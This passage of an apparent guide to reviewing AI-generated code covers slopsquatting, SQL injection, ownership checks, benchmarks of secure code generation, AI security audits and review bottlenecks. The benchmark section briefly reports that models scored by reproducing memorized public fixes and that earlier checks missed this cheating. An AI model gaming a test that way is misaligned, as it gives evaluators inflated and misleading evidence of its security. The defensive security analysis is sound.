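The reviewer next checks any new packages, which are code that other people have published for reuse. A package runs with the same access as the shop's own code. Many packages can also run commands during installation, so the reviewer should ideally look at a new one before CI installs it.

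Generated code might import a package that doesn't exist, because language models sometimes invent plausible package names. Attackers can exploit this through what security researchers call slopsquatting. They ask models for code, collect the invented names, and publish malicious packages under those names on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, or on npm, its JavaScript counterpart. Then they wait for someone to install one.

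Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected nearly 200,000 answers to programming questions from five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, then checked the package names against the live registries. The models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, about the same as commercial models in 2024. All five models produced 104 of the same invented names, so a malicious package registered under one of those names could reach users of several companies' models. Churilov estimates that a search on this scale costs about $1,160.

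Most of these invented names do little harm, because installing a package that doesn't exist fails. Only about 1% of them appeared on the registries within six months. But at least 23 of the names the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it, and someone registered another with malware after Churilov's test. An agent that runs its own code should notice a missing package, but it gets no warning if an attacker has already registered the name.

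Checking that a package exists doesn't show that it is the right one. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested a detector on coding models that run on a developer's own computer. Half of the invented package names it flagged were already on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, including `pil`. Python programmers write `import PIL` to use an image library whose package is called Pillow, so anyone who guesses the package name from the import gets the wrong one.

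The reviewer should look at the file that lists the project's dependencies as well as the import lines. If the change adds a package, she should check who maintains it, how old it is and whether it links to the project she expects. Tools can compare the package with lists of known vulnerabilities and malware, but they miss attacks that nobody has reported yet. Often the easiest check is whether the change needs the package at all. For example, if the change uses `invoice_csv_tools` only to write CSV files, the author can remove the package without investigating it, because Python can write them by itself.

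### What static analysis finds

Static analysis finds the fault in the query. If an attacker sends `' OR '1'='1` as the status, the database receives this:

```sql
SELECT id, issued_on, total FROM invoices
WHERE customer_id = 17 AND status = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The last condition is always true, and the database evaluates `AND` before `OR`, so the query returns every invoice in the shop. This attack is called SQL injection, after the query's language. A security scanner treats text from a web request as untrusted and follows it through the program. If the text reaches a risky operation such as `db.execute` without first passing through a step that makes it safe, the scanner reports it. The same rule works for a shop or a hospital because the pattern doesn't depend on what the program is for.

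The standard fix is to send the value separately from the query, so that the database can't run it as instructions. This clears the scanner's warning, but customer 17 can still download customer 18's invoices, because `@login_required` only checks that the caller has logged in.

Scanners usually miss this ownership fault because the code contains no suspicious pattern. The customer number is a valid whole number, and the query is ordinary. The endpoint is wrong only because the shop doesn't let customers see each other's invoices, and that rule doesn't appear in the code. The same endpoint would be correct if only the shop's accountants could use it.

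A team can write its own scanner rule, for example one requiring every query on the invoices table to use the logged-in customer's number. This would catch a forgotten check, but it would also raise false alarms on the accountants' endpoint and might accept a check that compares the wrong two numbers.

### Reading the security decisions

Manual reading is slow, so the reviewer concentrates on the lines that control who can do what. She first checks that every new endpoint, including any the agent added for testing, has authentication, which establishes who the caller is. Then, for each record the code reads or changes, she looks for the line that connects it to the caller, which is missing from the export.

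The author could compare the number in the address with the logged-in customer's number. It is safer not to accept a number from the caller at all:

```python
import csv, io

@app.get("/account/invoices/export")
@login_required
def export_invoices():
    status = request.args.get("status", "paid")
    if status not in {"paid", "unpaid"}:
        abort(400)
    rows = db.execute(
        "SELECT id, issued_on, total FROM invoices "
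        "WHERE customer_id = ? AND status = ?",
        (current_user.customer_id, status),
    )
    out = io.StringIO()
    writer = csv.writer(out)
    writer.writerow(["id", "issued_on", "total"])
    writer.writerows(rows)
    return Response(out.getvalue(), mimetype="text/csv")
```

The program now takes the customer's number from her login, so she can't change it by editing the address. The question marks are placeholders for values that the program sends separately. `status` can only be one of two words, and Python's standard `csv` module replaces the unknown package.

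The reviewer also considers how input could cause problems later. If the agent adds an option to sort the export, the code can't pass the column name separately from the query, as it does a value, so it needs a fixed list of allowed columns. If the export includes customers' notes, a note that begins with an equals sign may run as a formula when someone opens the file in a spreadsheet.

She checks cryptographic code for outdated methods, keys written into the code and predictable random numbers. For example, if the shop emails customers a private download link, the random part of the link should come from Python's `secrets` module, because an attacker may be able to predict the output of the `random` module. She also checks that the code denies access when an error occurs, and that error messages and logs don't reveal passwords or customers' data.

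Some faults are hard to see even when the reviewer is looking at the right function. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent writing the password check for Django, a Python web framework. The agent's function returned immediately if an account had no usable password, so an attacker could measure response times to learn which usernames exist. The secure version runs a pretend check first, so that every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's function accepted and rejected the right passwords, and a reviewer who didn't know about timing attacks might well have preferred its shorter code.

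### Settings and hostile tests

An agent can write a safe endpoint for exporting invoices and still expose them through a setting. If large exports take too long to download directly, the agent might save them in cloud storage and make the folder public so that the links work. The Python code may look fine, but a single line in a configuration file lets anyone read the invoices.

The reviewer reads changes to build scripts, permissions and infrastructure separately, checking whether they give a program, an account or the public more access than before, and whether the feature needs that access. For example, if an export feature only reads invoices, its database account shouldn't gain permission to edit them. Specialized scanners are good at finding common mistakes such as publicly accessible storage. But if someone changes a setting directly in the cloud provider's control panel, the change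 isn't in the diff, so both the scanners and the reviewer will miss it.

In the last pass, the reviewer runs the code with hostile input. The most useful test for the export creates two customers, logs in as one and requests the other's invoices. It fails on the agent's first version. A test with only one customer would pass, because she would get exactly the invoices she expected. Other tests can call the endpoint without logging in, put a quotation mark in `status` or request a huge number of invoices.

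Fuzzers automate part of this by sending large numbers of random or malformed inputs. They are good at finding crashes, but they would probably miss the ownership fault because the server returns a normal file. Handwritten tests cover only the attacks someone thought of, but they keep running after the merge, so they can catch the mistake if an agent removes the ownership check months later.

### How often models write vulnerable code

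Early research looked mainly at whether generated code was secure and ignored whether it worked. The 2021 study *Asleep at the Keyboard?* tested GitHub's Copilot this way, covering 18 types of weakness. Under such a test, a program that does nothing counts as secure. Newer studies count a solution as a success only if it works and resists the attack.

Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, SusVibes, contains 186 features from open-source Python projects, covering 79 types of weakness. Developers had once written each feature with a vulnerability that they later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and had an agent write it again from a description that didn't mention the vulnerability. They then ran separate tests for function and security. SWE-agent, an agent using Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57.0% of the features, but code that was also secure for only 11.8%.

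Several groups have since tested newer models on the same or similar tasks. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* extends SusVibes to 200 tasks. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a study by Ilya Kabanov that combined SusVibes with an older test of short code snippets. Endor Labs reports results from November 2026 in *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*.

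| Test | Agent or model | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Endor Labs, April 2026 | Cursor with GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% |
| Kabanov, July 2026 | Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 83% to 95% | 24% to 36% |
| Endor Labs, November 2026 | Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.2 | 64.8% | 36.9% |

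By these figures, 79% of Claude 4 Sonnet's working solutions were vulnerable, compared with about 43% of Fable 5.2's. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the original fixes are public and a model may have memorized them. Endor Labs removed 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions for this reason. Compagna (2026), who works on the benchmark, found that the benchmark's earlier checks had missed some of this cheating, so some older scores may be too high. Endor Labs sells security tools for coding agents, and Checkmarx, another security company, funded Kabanov's study.

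These results are good evidence that when a feature is easy to implement insecurely, passing its functional tests is little reassurance that it is secure. The percentages don't measure the chance that an ordinary change contains a vulnerability, because the researchers chose features that people had already gotten wrong. The original developers would have scored zero on their first attempts, so the results also can't show that agents are worse than people.

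Other benchmarks show similar results, though they vary widely between tasks. *BaxBench* tests models on writing whole server applications. In its original 2025 results, attacks succeeded against around half of the working programs. On the 105 C and C++ tasks in *SecureVibeBench* (2026), the best agent produced correct and secure code 23.8% of the time. The best setup on *SecRepoBench* reached 53.5%, perhaps because its agents only had to complete a partly written feature.

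Veracode (2026) reports much higher scores. In its October test, models wrote secure code in 62% of tasks on average, up from 55% in the *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol scored highest, at 73%. Veracode checks the generated code with its own static analysis tool, so its figures reflect only flaws that a scanner can detect, and scanners miss most missing ownership checks. Models made for programming don't seem to do better. In Veracode's summer report, *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding*, they averaged 51%, while general-purpose models averaged 52%.

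Asking models for secure code helps only a little. In Kabanov's study, telling models to follow security best practice raised the share of secure solutions by 1 to 8 percentage points on the tasks from real projects. Asking them to reason harder didn't improve security and halved the number of working solutions. When Zhao and colleagues told their agent exactly which type of weakness to avoid, its share of secure solutions rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%.

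Splitting the work into separate steps worked better. Kabanov had models write a threat model (a description of what attackers might try) before writing any code, which raised the share of code that was secure to between 43% and 49%. Adding a security review afterwards raised it to between 47% and 56%, but the whole process used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone. In several cases, the threat model included the exact defense needed, but the code left it out. If an agent has written a threat model, a reviewer can therefore look for the line of code that implements each defense.

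### How well people find vulnerabilities

People also miss many vulnerabilities, especially if nobody asks them to look. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 participants, most of them experienced developers, review 160 lines of Java that registered users for a website. The researchers had planted two vulnerabilities. The code logged the user's email address and unencrypted password when a database query failed, and it protected passwords with MD5, which has well-known weaknesses. The researchers randomly varied what they told the reviewers about security.

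| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist made for this change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues say that the instructions made reviewers eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of reviewers who found the MD5 vulnerability roughly tripled, which is still a large effect for one sentence of instructions. Adding a checklist made no further significant difference, even though both checklists included items about the planted faults.

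The effect may be smaller at work, where reviewers would see the same request on every change and might stop noticing it. The participants also didn't know the project, and most people who opened the experiment never finished it. But the reasons reviewers gave for missing the faults are believable. Some had concentrated on structure and readability. One thought there would be "some separate security assessment", which nobody will do if everyone on a team assumes the same.

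A team can avoid this by asking a named person for a separate security review, at least for risky changes. That person should also know about security, since most of the reviewers who missed MD5 after being told to look for security problems said they lacked the knowledge. A second reviewer may also help if the two tend to miss different things.

### AI security audits

AI systems have become good at finding vulnerabilities in existing software. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that an attacker could have used to take control of a server without logging in. About 70% of websites use PHP, according to Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell*. Popular AI (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that the flaws had survived for years, and that AI helped researchers turn them into working attacks and helped defenders test the repairs. Reviewing a website's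 own changes wouldn't have found these flaws, because they were in PHP itself.

OpenAI said that AI had found the flaws before attackers did, but the lead was short. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the fixes were out. Many operators took their websites offline, but Popular AI points out that this was a precaution and not evidence that those sites had been hacked.

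Firefox was another success besides PHP. Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026) reports that a model from Anthropic's Mythos family helped uncover 271 vulnerabilities in the browser, some up to 20 years old.

These discoveries are strong evidence that an AI audit is worth running, but weaker evidence that a change is safe when an audit finds nothing. An audit of a large old program is useful if it finds one serious flaw, even if it misses ten others. But a team deciding whether to merge the invoice export wants to know that no serious flaw remains.

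Benchmark scores vary greatly with the task. On Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which tests finding and patching security bugs, the best model scored 80.36% in November and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 75.48%. In BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026), agents attack 100 practice websites and services without seeing the source code, which a team reviewing its own code could provide. An attack counts as a success only if the agent proves every step. The best model solved 22, and Haiku 5.5 solved none.

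The team can also put the ownership rule in the auditor's instructions, as it would for an AI reviewer, and have the auditor look for every endpoint that breaks it.

Someone still has to confirm what the audit reports. Suppose it lists 40 possible vulnerabilities in the shop's code, eight of them are real, and a developer needs 90 minutes to check each one. Checking all 40 takes 60 hours, or seven and a half hours for each real flaw, before anyone starts fixing them. That time is well spent if one of the eight would have exposed every customer's invoices, but few teams could spend that long every week. Kabanov's study also identified false alarms as a problem for defenders.

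Teams can reduce this work by asking the auditor to demonstrate each flaw on a test copy of the system. For the export, that would be a request made while logged in as customer 17 that returns customer 18's invoices, which a developer can confirm in a minute. A report without a working demonstration can wait, but the team shouldn't dismiss it, because some real flaws are hard to exploit on demand.

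Flaws in widely used software take more work to handle because many organizations have to prepare fixes before the details become public. In *PHP2Shell* (2026), Moussouris expects many more of these coordinated disclosures as people use AI to audit the same basic software. Attackers can run audits too. In Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), the best model with freely downloadable weights beat Claude Opus 4.8 at finding vulnerabilities when both had only a prompt. Teams should therefore probably plan for less time between a flaw's discovery and the first attack.

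## How far checking has fallen behind generation

A team can express its audit gap as the share of merged lines that nobody examined to the depth its rules assume:

audit gap = 1 − (lines examined to that depth ÷ lines merged)

Suppose the online shop requires a second developer to read and understand every line. If the team merges 10,000 lines in a week and colleagues read and understand 6,000 of them, the audit gap is 40%.

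The number of approvals doesn't show how far checking has fallen behind generation. Every merged line may have an approval, because the protected branch requires one, but GitHub records the same approval whether the reviewer spent two hours on a change or ten seconds. When reviewers get busier and read less, approvals still rise with merges while the gap between generated and checked code widens.

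A team can only estimate how carefully its reviewers read code. It could pick 20 merged changes at random each month and ask the reviewers which parts they read, though some will probably exaggerate. The measure also treats all lines alike, even though 100 unread lines of payment code matter more than 1,000 unread lines of documentation. It also depends on the team's rules, since a team that stops requiring anyone to read documentation changes shrinks its gap without reading anything more. That may be sensible, but the team should then report the new rule next to the new number.

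### The gap at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly measuring the gap between generating and reviewing code. It studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company's records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

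Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
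| A person approved it without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI reviewer reviewed it | About 19% | About 84% |

If the rules assume that a person reads every change, these figures give a rough range for the gap. By the end, the gap was at least 32%, the share of pull requests with no human review. People who approved without comment may have read everything and found nothing wrong, or read nothing. If none of them read carefully and everyone who commented did, the gap was 79%. The same calculation gives a range of 11% to 61% for the earlier period.

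The range counts pull requests, not lines, and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Some of the increase was also deliberate, because late in the study the company began letting some changes through with AI review and automatic approval. Changes approved under such a rule aren't part of the gap as defined here.

For every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, it had about 310 by April 2026. Of these, the number with no human reviewer rose from 11 to about 99, while the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65. The number of reviewers also grew by half, so each commented on only slightly more pull requests than before. He et al. found that the median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had time for about as many careful reviews as before, and to have approved most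 of the extra changes without comment.

The software didn't obviously get worse. Reverts didn't become a larger share of pull requests, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they had no data on production incidents, and a team reverts only the faults it notices. The company also gave its developers unlimited AI budgets and pushed them to use the tools, so the gap between generation and checking may have grown faster there than at most companies.

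### How a review queue builds up

Suppose the shop has eight reviewers who each spend 90 minutes a day on reviews, and a change takes 30 minutes to review. Together they have 720 minutes, enough for 24 changes a day. In a simple queue model, the average time from submitting a change to getting a decision is 1/(24 − arrivals) days, where arrivals is the number of changes submitted per day. At 23 changes a day, the average is one day, even though the reviewers have time for one more change.

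| Changes submitted per day | Average time to a decision | In an eight-hour working day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1/12 of a day | 40 minutes |
| 18 | 1/6 of a day | 80 minutes |
| 22 | 1/2 of a day | 4 hours |
| 23 | 1 day | 8 hours |
| 24 or more | No stable average | The wait keeps growing |

A 28% increase in changes, from 18 a day to 23, makes the average wait six times as long. Changes arrive irregularly, and reviewers can't save free time from a quiet morning for a busy afternoon. The less spare time they have, the longer the backlog from a busy spell takes to clear.

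If an agent helps the authors submit 30 changes a day, the backlog grows by six a day. After 20 working days, 120 changes are waiting, or five full days of reviewing. To keep pace, the reviewers have to cut their time per change from 30 minutes to 24. That still leaves them no spare time, so waits would remain long and unpredictable. To get back to an average of 80 minutes, they would have to spend only 20 minutes on each change.

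Agents can also make changes longer. If the average change grows by half, reading it with the same care takes 45 minutes, and 30 changes need 22.5 hours of reviewing a day, but the team has only 12. If the team merges all 30 anyway, it records 30 approvals however the reviewers divide their time. If they spend 45 minutes on each change, they can finish 16, and the audit gap is at least 47%. If they divide their time equally among all 30, each change gets 24 of the 45 minutes it needs, and perhaps none meets the standard.

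This model treats the eight reviewers as one very fast reviewer with a single queue. It assumes that changes arrive at random, that review times vary randomly around the average (following an exponential distribution), and that each change needs only one round. It also assumes that any reviewer can take any change, which is often wrong. Suppose each of the eight owns a separate part of the code. Each can then review three changes a day, and if 18 arrive, each receives an average of 2.25. The average time to a decision becomes 1/(3 − 2.25), or one and a third days, instead of 80 minutes. The staffing and workload are the same, but one reviewer can be overloaded while another has nothing to do.

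Ninety minutes a day, or 7.5 hours a week, is also generous. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) cites earlier findings that open-source developers spend 6.4 hours a week on review, by their own estimate, and developers at Google spend 3.2. At 3.2 hours each, the shop's eight reviewers could handle only about ten changes a day. But real teams adapt when a queue gets long, for example by assigning more reviewers, so a backlog rarely grows as steadily as in the model.

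### What happened at hundreds of companies

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) looked for a review bottleneck in data from Jellyfish, which makes software for tracking the work of engineering teams. The data combine activity on code-hosting services with calendars, personnel records, records of AI use and tasks in Jira, a work-tracking program. The August 4, 2026 version of the paper covers about 300 million events at 718 companies between January 2021 and March 2026.

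Chen and Stratton used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time among companies that adopted agents on different dates. Simply comparing companies that use agents with companies that don't would be misleading, because the two groups probably differed beforehand. Suppose one company adopts agents in March and its pull requests rise from 100 a week to 140, while over the same months a company that hasn't adopted agents yet goes from 100 to 115. The estimated effect of the agents is the difference between the two increases, 25 pull requests a week.

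This works only if the two companies would otherwise have followed similar paths. The economists argue that adoption dates depended partly on how long security checks, legal approval and trials took, which has little to do with how fast a company was growing. That is plausible, but a company might reorganize its teams in the month it buys agents, and the economists would then attribute the effects of both changes to the agents.

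A later version, dated November 14, uses data up to August 2026 from 720,542 developers at 655 companies. *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), a German podcast episode from Software Architektur im Stream, also describes this sample. The November figures in the table come from Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). The August figures for code and finished tasks come from the paper. The August review figures deserve less confidence because they come from an AI-written article, Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026).

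| Effect of adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1%, from submission to approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Pull requests where a reviewer requested changes | From 13% to about 25% | Not reported by Woodruff |
| Finished Jira tasks | Small, not statistically significant | +13.7%, borderline |

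Commits also rose by 20% in the August version. Earlier AI assistants, which mainly suggested code, had much smaller effects. They raised pull requests by 5%, which wasn't statistically significant.

The August version ruled out an increase in finished tasks of more than 12%, and the November estimate is slightly above that limit. Some of the extra code does become finished work, although finished work has grown much less than code. Headlines saying that agents produce more code but no more finished work are out of date, or at least too strong. Bigger tasks could have hidden a larger gain, but the tasks don't seem to have grown. Chen and Stratton trained a program to predict how long each task would take an engineer and found no change in the average.

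Companies responded by having people do more reviewing. According to Woodruff, the November version estimates that review labor rose by 43.4% while coding labor fell by 22.7%. AI reviewers had taken over little of the work by March 2026. Pipeline Mag reports that nearly 80% of the companies had used one, but the tools reviewed only 10.8% of pull requests. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI reviewed about 84% of pull requests.

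These results don't show the audit gap. Review time here is calendar time, so a change that waits three days for a one-minute approval has a long review time. The increase in comments suggests that reviewers at most of these companies were still paying attention. Woodruff had written two days earlier that most teams respond to agents by approving changes without really reading them, and he withdrew the claim after seeing the paper. But he notes that companies paying for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than average. He also says that bug reports per developer didn't change significantly, but the paper has no data on incidents.

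Woodruff is more worried about the economists' forecast. In their simulation, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. Five-year forecasts about AI are very uncertain, but numbers like these could lead managers to demand faster approvals. A team can speed up approvals by making smaller changes and writing better tests, or by reading less of the code, and its average approval time would fall either way.

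### From commits to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed individual developers instead of companies. The study combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools, for more than 100,000 developers. It matched each developer who started using a tool with a similar developer who was active exactly one year earlier. Comparing developers from the same year would have been less reliable, since many who appeared not to use AI may have used it privately.

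The effects shrink at each stage from writing code to releasing it. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work beside a developer and agents that work alone.

| What the researchers counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files edited | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

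In other words, developers made 180% more commits but only about 30% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a weak-link model. At each stage, a person has to act on the work from the previous stage, such as by checking code or preparing a release. If more incoming work can't replace that person's effort, the stage where people have the least time limits everything after it. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another, at 0.25. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra human effort, while above 1, enough extra code could make up for any shortage of effort.

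Suppose the work arriving at a stage grows by a factor of A while human effort stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.25, the stage's output grows by a factor of

(θ × A^(−3) + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

Here θ (theta) is how heavily the stage depends on incoming work rather than human effort. If θ is one half, a value chosen only for illustration, twice as much code raises output by 21%, ten times as much raises it by 26%, and even an unlimited amount raises it by no more than 26%. Making reviewers and testers a little faster would then help the shop more than buying another coding agent.

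But the measurements are weaker evidence of a review bottleneck than they appear. The researchers collected code activity only from the main branches of public repositories, so the commits they counted had already been merged. Review before merging can't explain why those commits led to so few extra releases. The biggest drop, from lines to files, comes earlier and may just mean that agents write a lot of code per file.

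Releases also don't have to keep up with commits. A team that releases its software every Friday makes 52 releases a year whether each contains ten changes or thirty. The 30% figure also leaves out agents that work alone. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't estimate these agents' effect on releases because the agents can't release software directly. Without these agents, the increase in commits is about 140%, which is a fairer comparison. The difference is still large and supports the general idea that faster coding speeds up the rest of the work much less, but it doesn't show that review is the main reason.

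### Four explanations for the bottleneck

More volume is the simplest explanation, though it doesn't obviously explain why reviewers ask for more repairs. Woodruff reports that changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, as we would expect from the queue example when pull requests rise by about a third. But busy reviewers should, if anything, comment less on each change, as they did at the company with the doubling target.

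In the August figures, reviewers requested changes on nearly twice as large a share of pull requests, even though the pull requests hadn't grown significantly. Worse drafts would explain this. Pipeline Mag concludes that quality is more of a problem than volume, so hiring more reviewers wouldn't address the cause. The paper's model allows for this explanation, but the economists didn't measure the quality of the drafts separately.

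He et al. found a different pattern when they compared pull requests that the company had labeled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the doubling target, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge and received about 9% more human comments, but they didn't go through more rounds of revision. If the code had needed much more repair, the number of rounds should have risen too. But the study covers only one company, and developers may have given AI the easier tasks.

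Reviewers might also be demanding more of code that is no worse than before. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that AI-generated commits had caused outages, after which the company required a senior engineer to approve AI-generated code. Only one person could approve changes on the project, and they looked at the junior engineer's work about once a week. A rule like this could create a long queue even if every draft were perfect. Woodruff points out that this account is one story from 21 interviews, so it doesn't show how common such rules are. Reviewers may also be stricter without a formal rule. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, far more reviewers said they would block a change over an unresolved doubt if it came from an AI than if it came from a person.

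Finally, something other than review may limit how much teams finish. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25% to 35% of software development work, with the rest going to tasks such as review, debugging, meetings and understanding what customers need. If the share is 30% and agents eliminate it, the other 70% remains, so a team can finish at most 43% more work (1 ÷ 0.7). A 13.7% increase in finished tasks would then be unsurprising even if nobody waited for a review.

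Companies that sell development tools report similar problems, but their figures deserve less weight because many of them sell a remedy. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, describes data on 28 million automated runs from CircleCI, which sells continuous integration. Activity was very high on developers' branches but flat or falling on main branches. Slow review could cause that, but so could failing tests or experiments that developers never meant to merge. IT Brew reports that 85% of the 1,528 professionals in a GitLab survey thought AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it. GitLab's report also lists compliance, security scanning, deployment and incident response as places where work waits.

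Anthropic's experience suggests that several bottlenecks can appear together. According to O'Reilly, Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code, said in June 2026 that verification, review and security were slowing her team down, while writing code and tests rarely did anymore. She also singled out continuous integration as a bottleneck.

Bottlenecks outside review probably account for much of the gap between the increase in code and the increase in releases, but they can't easily explain why review itself became slower. The larger volume of code can explain much of the wait for review. The extra comments and requests for changes suggest that drafts got worse or reviewers got stricter, and company-wide averages can't distinguish between the two. An experiment could distinguish them by having reviewers judge a mix of drafts by agents and people under the same rules, without knowing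 which were which.

A team can often find its bottleneck from the times in its records. If most changes wait a long time before anyone opens them, the reviewers have more than they can handle. If changes go back and forth more often than they used to, the team should compare recent drafts with older ones and check whether its standards have changed. If most delays come from waiting for one senior engineer's approval, the team can train a second approver. If changes merge quickly but take weeks to reach customers, faster review won't help much.

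## What reviewers still check and what they let go

Reviewers who receive twice as many changes but have no more time must skip some checks. The most detailed account of what they skip comes from Microsoft, where Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers and then surveyed 2,590 others between July 29 and August 21, 2026.

The researchers chose most of the interviewees from the people who commented on the most pull requests in two very large repositories. For the survey, they emailed 28,130 randomly chosen people who had recently commented on code, and 9% gave usable answers. Developers with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply, and the most overloaded ones may have ignored the email. Everyone was describing their own work, at a company that gives developers plenty of AI tools and encourages them to experiment.

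### What Microsoft's developers say has changed

The survey asked people who had reviewed code before AI tools became common how their work now compares with then. Most of these questions had about 240 to 320 respondents each, and the one about keeping up had 825. The remaining percentages represent people who saw no change or had no opinion.

| Compared with the time before AI-written code | Agree, or more often | Disagree, or less often |
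|---|---|---|
| My reviews focus on higher-level concerns, such as design and intent | 71% | 14% |
| Changes are too large | 60% | 13% |
| I find it harder to keep up with the volume | 56% | 22% |
| I spend more effort checking that a change solves the right problem | 56% | 15% |
| Authors can't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| I review less thoroughly than I want to | 47% | 19% |
| Authors discuss the design with me less in advance | 44% | 20% |
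| Code looks right but is subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| The same mistakes appear in many changes | 24% | 32% |
| The description lacks context I need | 20% | 47% |

Interviewees described both good and bad sides of the move to higher-level concerns. One said that when machines handle the small problems, people can discuss the big ones more richly. Another said he now reviews more changes "on the top level" because he has to choose what to focus on. The survey can't show which is more common, but 35% of respondents said that at least half the time they review less thoroughly than they want, which means many have given up detail reluctantly.

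Some of this higher-level work used to happen before anyone wrote code. A developer who wanted to move the shop's discount check to the server would once have asked a colleague first, because a bad design could waste a week. With an agent, she can build it in an afternoon and submit it, so the reviewer has to judge the design and the code together. One engineering manager in the study encourages this because it shortens the process.

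Reviewers can't always judge a change's intent separately from its details, though. One interviewee described an agent's change that fixed the reported problem but would have broken how people view their mail about 99% of the time. The team noticed the flaw only after merging the change. A reviewer who checked only whether it solved the right problem would have approved it.

Reviewers used to decide how closely to read a change partly by how much they trusted the colleague who submitted it. Now they often can't tell how much attention that colleague gave to an agent's work. One interviewee said every change now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's.

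Interviewees complained that authors ignored their comments and that the same mistakes kept coming back, but survey respondents said both happen less often than before. Interviewees had heavier review loads, and some worked on old code that agents handle badly, which may explain the difference. If so, a company-wide average understates these problems for the few people who do the most reviewing.

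### Why AI review hasn't obviously eased the load

Most of the surveyed developers like AI review. Seventy-eight percent say it has improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% say it has made the quality worse. Sixty-eight percent say it has made them faster, and 11% say it has made them slower.

People who used AI more in code review didn't find it easier to keep up. Newman and colleagues measured whether people had used AI to review, whether they had seen AI comments on changes they reviewed, and how often each happened. None of these four measures was associated with less difficulty keeping up, and people who had used AI to review reported slightly more difficulty.

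Overloaded reviewers have the most reason to use AI review, so this doesn't show that it fails. Suppose one reviewer at the shop gets 10 changes a week and spends 30 minutes on each, five hours in all. Another gets 30 changes and uses AI, which cuts her time to 20 minutes each. She spends ten hours a week and finds it harder to keep up than her colleague does, but without AI she would spend 15. One interviewee said he wrote his review agent because he could have spent eight hours a day on reviews alone.

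There were also few non-users to compare with, since 82% of respondents had used AI to review and only 1% had no experience of AI review. If AI saves time, a team may use that time to submit more changes, leaving its reviewers as busy as before. A company could get a better answer by giving the same AI reviewer to randomly chosen teams a few months before the others.

The favorable ratings are weak evidence too, because developers were judging their own reviews and people don't know which bugs they missed. Of those asked, 54% said AI comments missed some important problems at least half the time. And 46% said they worried at least half the time after relying on AI that they hadn't looked closely enough themselves.

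### The remedies reviewers prefer

Newman and colleagues asked developers which remedies they had used or seen, and which two helped most. The table shows nine of the 14 remedies that didn't specifically involve AI review.

| Remedy | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own changes before submitting | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
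| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
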